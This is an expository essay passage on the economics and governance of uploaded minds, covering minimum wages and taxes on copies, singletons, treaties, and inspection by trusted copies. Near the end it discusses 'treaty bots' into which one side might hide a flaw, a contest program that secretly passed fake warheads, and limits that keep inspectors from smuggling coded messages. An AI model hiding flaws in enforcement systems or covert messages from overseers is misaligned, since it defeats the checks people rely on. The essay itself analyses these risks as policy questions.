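If the law sets a minimum wage of 4 dollars an hour, employers in the legal trade hire 625,000 copies, the same number as under the quota. But the law doesn't limit how many copies people make. If 2.5 million already exist, three quarters of them lose their jobs and can't pay for their hardware. Many would be willing to work illegally for 2 dollars an hour.

Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage was above the natural wage, the more eager business people would be to evade it. They could do this with hidden copies of themselves, and he thought only draconian enforcement might stop them. Suppose the natural wage is $2 an hour and inspectors detect one illegal hour of work in 1,000. If the minimum is $2.20, an employer who pays $2 saves 20 cents an hour, so a fine above $200 would deter her. If the minimum is $4, the fine has to be above $2,000. An employer's own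 copies may also be less likely to report her than strangers.

A minimum wage might also fail to raise what legal workers keep. If thousands of copies want each job, some will offer to secretly pay the employer for it, and these payments could cancel out the extra wage. Copies owned by a company wouldn't benefit, since they receive no wage.

### Taxing copies

If politicians felt they had to act, Hanson advised taxing uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose from the change. He argued that total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than in a world without uploads. He added in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

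Suppose the government charges 2 dollars for every hour a copy runs and divides the money among the 1,000 original human lawyers.

| | No tax | Tax of $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 2,500,000 | 625,000 |
| Hourly wage | $2 | $4 |
| Left for each copy after tax | $2 | $2 |
| Income of the fixed factor's owners, per hour | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Tax revenue, per hour | none | $1,250,000 |

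Each human receives 1,250 dollars an hour, while each copy still only covers its running cost. This fits Hanson's remark, although in the long run the copies do not bear the tax, because their wage rises by the full 2 dollars. The tax falls on the owners of the fixed factor, who lose half their income.

Copies that already exist when the tax begins could suffer much more. At first the tax takes everything they earn, and three quarters of them have to stop running before the wage reaches 4 dollars. A tax on making new copies would spare them. Sharing the revenue equally among all running copies would cancel out the tax, and copying would start again.

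Hanson doubted that politicians could easily identify the people who lose from copying. He warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise. He noted that sharply segregated groups, such as slaves, have often rebelled. He thought that letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else would best keep the peace.

### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom worried less about incomes than about the survival of eudaemonic agents, conscious agents that spend resources on worthwhile activities. He saw only two ways to protect them from more efficient rivals. Society could prevent such rivals from arising, or it could change the rules so that eudaemonic agents do well in competition.

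He thought prevention would fail. Even if minds are copied without error, they change in ways that are hard to predict as they learn, encounter new ideas, gain new abilities or exchange modules. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society that banned experiments and self-improvement.

Preventing new kinds of mind from appearing would also be too late. Some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more. If they uploaded, their copies would eventually dominate even if no new kind of mind appeared, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to exclude these people. He would use prevention only against specific dangers, for example by banning powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values. For less drastic changes, he suggests that an upload who alters her mind could appoint a copy of herself to monitor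 the alteration and reverse it if the copy disapproved.

So he preferred to change the rules. He denied that this would mean helping the weak, because laws and customs already affect which people leave the most descendants. Banning minds from outsourcing their functions would be expensive, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to work. A government could instead tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue only where it saved the most.

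A tax on outsourced minds can protect whole minds fairly cheaply if the whole minds are a small minority. In an earlier example, a fully outsourced mind cost 1.65 dollars an hour and a whole one cost 2 dollars. If whole minds make up a tenth of the population, a tax of 3.5 cents an hour on each outsourced mind pays for a subsidy of 31.5 cents an hour to each whole one, and both then cost 1.685 dollars. If whole minds are half the population, the tax has to be 17.5 cents.

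But an outsourced mind could gain 35 cents an hour by passing itself off as a whole one, and tax inspectors might find it hard to tell the difference. The subsidy also wouldn't make the whole minds rich if anyone could make more of them, because competition would still push their income down to what they cost to run.

People who value such minds could also pay for them without a government's help. Few people today think the state must tax investment so that people can have fun. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not be enough. Powerful rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or persuade governments to pass unfair laws, and the agents' own values might gradually change, as described earlier.

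His third reason is that people may leave others to pay. Suppose each of a million people would pay 100 dollars to ensure that eudaemonic agents survive, and that ensuring it would cost 10 dollars per person. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money given, a 10-dollar gift raises it by one in a million. That increase is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver, so a self-interested person gives nothing, even though everyone would be better off if all paid.

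### Why one country may not be enough

A country that taxed efficient minds to protect less efficient ones would probably grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose it grows by 40 percent a year while an equally large neighbour grows by 45 percent. After about 131 years, the neighbour would have 99 percent of their combined output. If those were monthly growth rates, this would take about 11 years.

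Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear among countries even if each could control it at home. Countries that foresaw this might drop their protections before anyone overtook them. He therefore thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could make such rules last. It would have no outside competitors, so it could keep policies that reduce output.

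Bostrom's examples of a singleton other than a conventional world government include a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and a shared moral code that ensures its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most people's lives alone, but it would have to stop anyone inside it from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. If it settled space, it could limit settlers to those who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass on that desire.

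Hanson told io9 that if most places were cautious about the first emulations, the few that welcomed them would soon dominate the world. Shulman adds that an economy that doubled every few weeks could quickly give one country overwhelming military power. Other countries might then abandon their strict rules to keep up.

### Could treaties or strong defences be enough?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that three things could hold back competitive pressure: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, and weapons technology that makes defence much easier than attack.

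As an example of cooperation, he describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who had to avoid overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot over every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries could perhaps agree on copying limits in a similar way, but a hidden copy in a data centre is much harder to notice than a boat in the wrong place.

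Assadi also discusses a proposal that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums as security, and suggests that this could work for other treaties. If a country could gain 10 billion dollars a year by secretly allowing unlimited copying, and detection took three years, the deposit would have to exceed 30 billion dollars to deter it. Even that would not deter a country that expected to become powerful enough to seize the deposit.

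Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could build "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. If both sides build one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. The less skilled side could instead design it alone and let the other side inspect it, but might not be able to build a good enough one.

Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows hidden flaws are a real danger. Contestants had to write a program that would look to expert judges as if it checked that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads, but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

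Strong defences would make agreements less necessary. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy suggests. If defence were easy enough, a region could limit copying and ignore faster-growing neighbours.

But defence alone would not keep wages up. If a region holds its lawyers' pay at 4 dollars an hour while foreign copies sell the same work online for 2, employers will buy the foreign work unless the region also restricts such imports. Secure borders would do more for people who live off property, since they could keep their land and savings. Bostrom acknowledges that strictly enforced property rights might limit eudaemonic agents' losses to resources they had never owned.

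Assadi thinks that if none of his three conditions holds, competition will take the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a world government, a 40 percent chance of strong cooperation without one, and a 50 percent chance of strong defences if both are missing. The chance that none of them holds is then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21 percent

These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. The true risk could be higher, since a world government able to limit copying might choose not to.

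### Inspection by copies, and the risk of permanent tyranny

Treaties between rivals would be easier to make if each side could inspect the other without learning its secrets. Shulman proposed that each side supply copies of a mind it trusts to serve as inspectors. These copies would form joint teams and search both countries for violations. An open-source program would protect the inspectors from tampering, and each would have an independent way to warn the world.

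The inspectors could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle secrets out in code. After a short time, the team would return to its saved state and forget what it had seen. If one inspector costs 2 dollars an hour to run and can watch 100 copies, inspection adds only 2 cents an hour to the cost of each copy.

Shulman thought many groups could join such an inspection system and eventually form a singleton. His plan relies on superorganisms, whose members accept deletion, and on each side knowing its own copies well enough to trust them. It doesn't solve the problem of computers that the inspectors don't know about.

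The greatest danger is that a system able to enforce such rules could also make a dictatorship permanent. Shulman notes that a state could have one loyal copy watching every other resident, and could use these copies to defend a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators depend on officials and soldiers who may change sides, but a ruler could keep replacing digital police with fresh copies from the same saved state. Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and leaves open whether trying to create a singleton now would be wise.

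Bostrom and Shulman suggest that several groups in society should jointly control any autonomous police or military force, to prevent a coup. They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove people's wish to reverse them. It would be hard to follow this advice while also creating a singleton before the fastest copiers become too strong to control.
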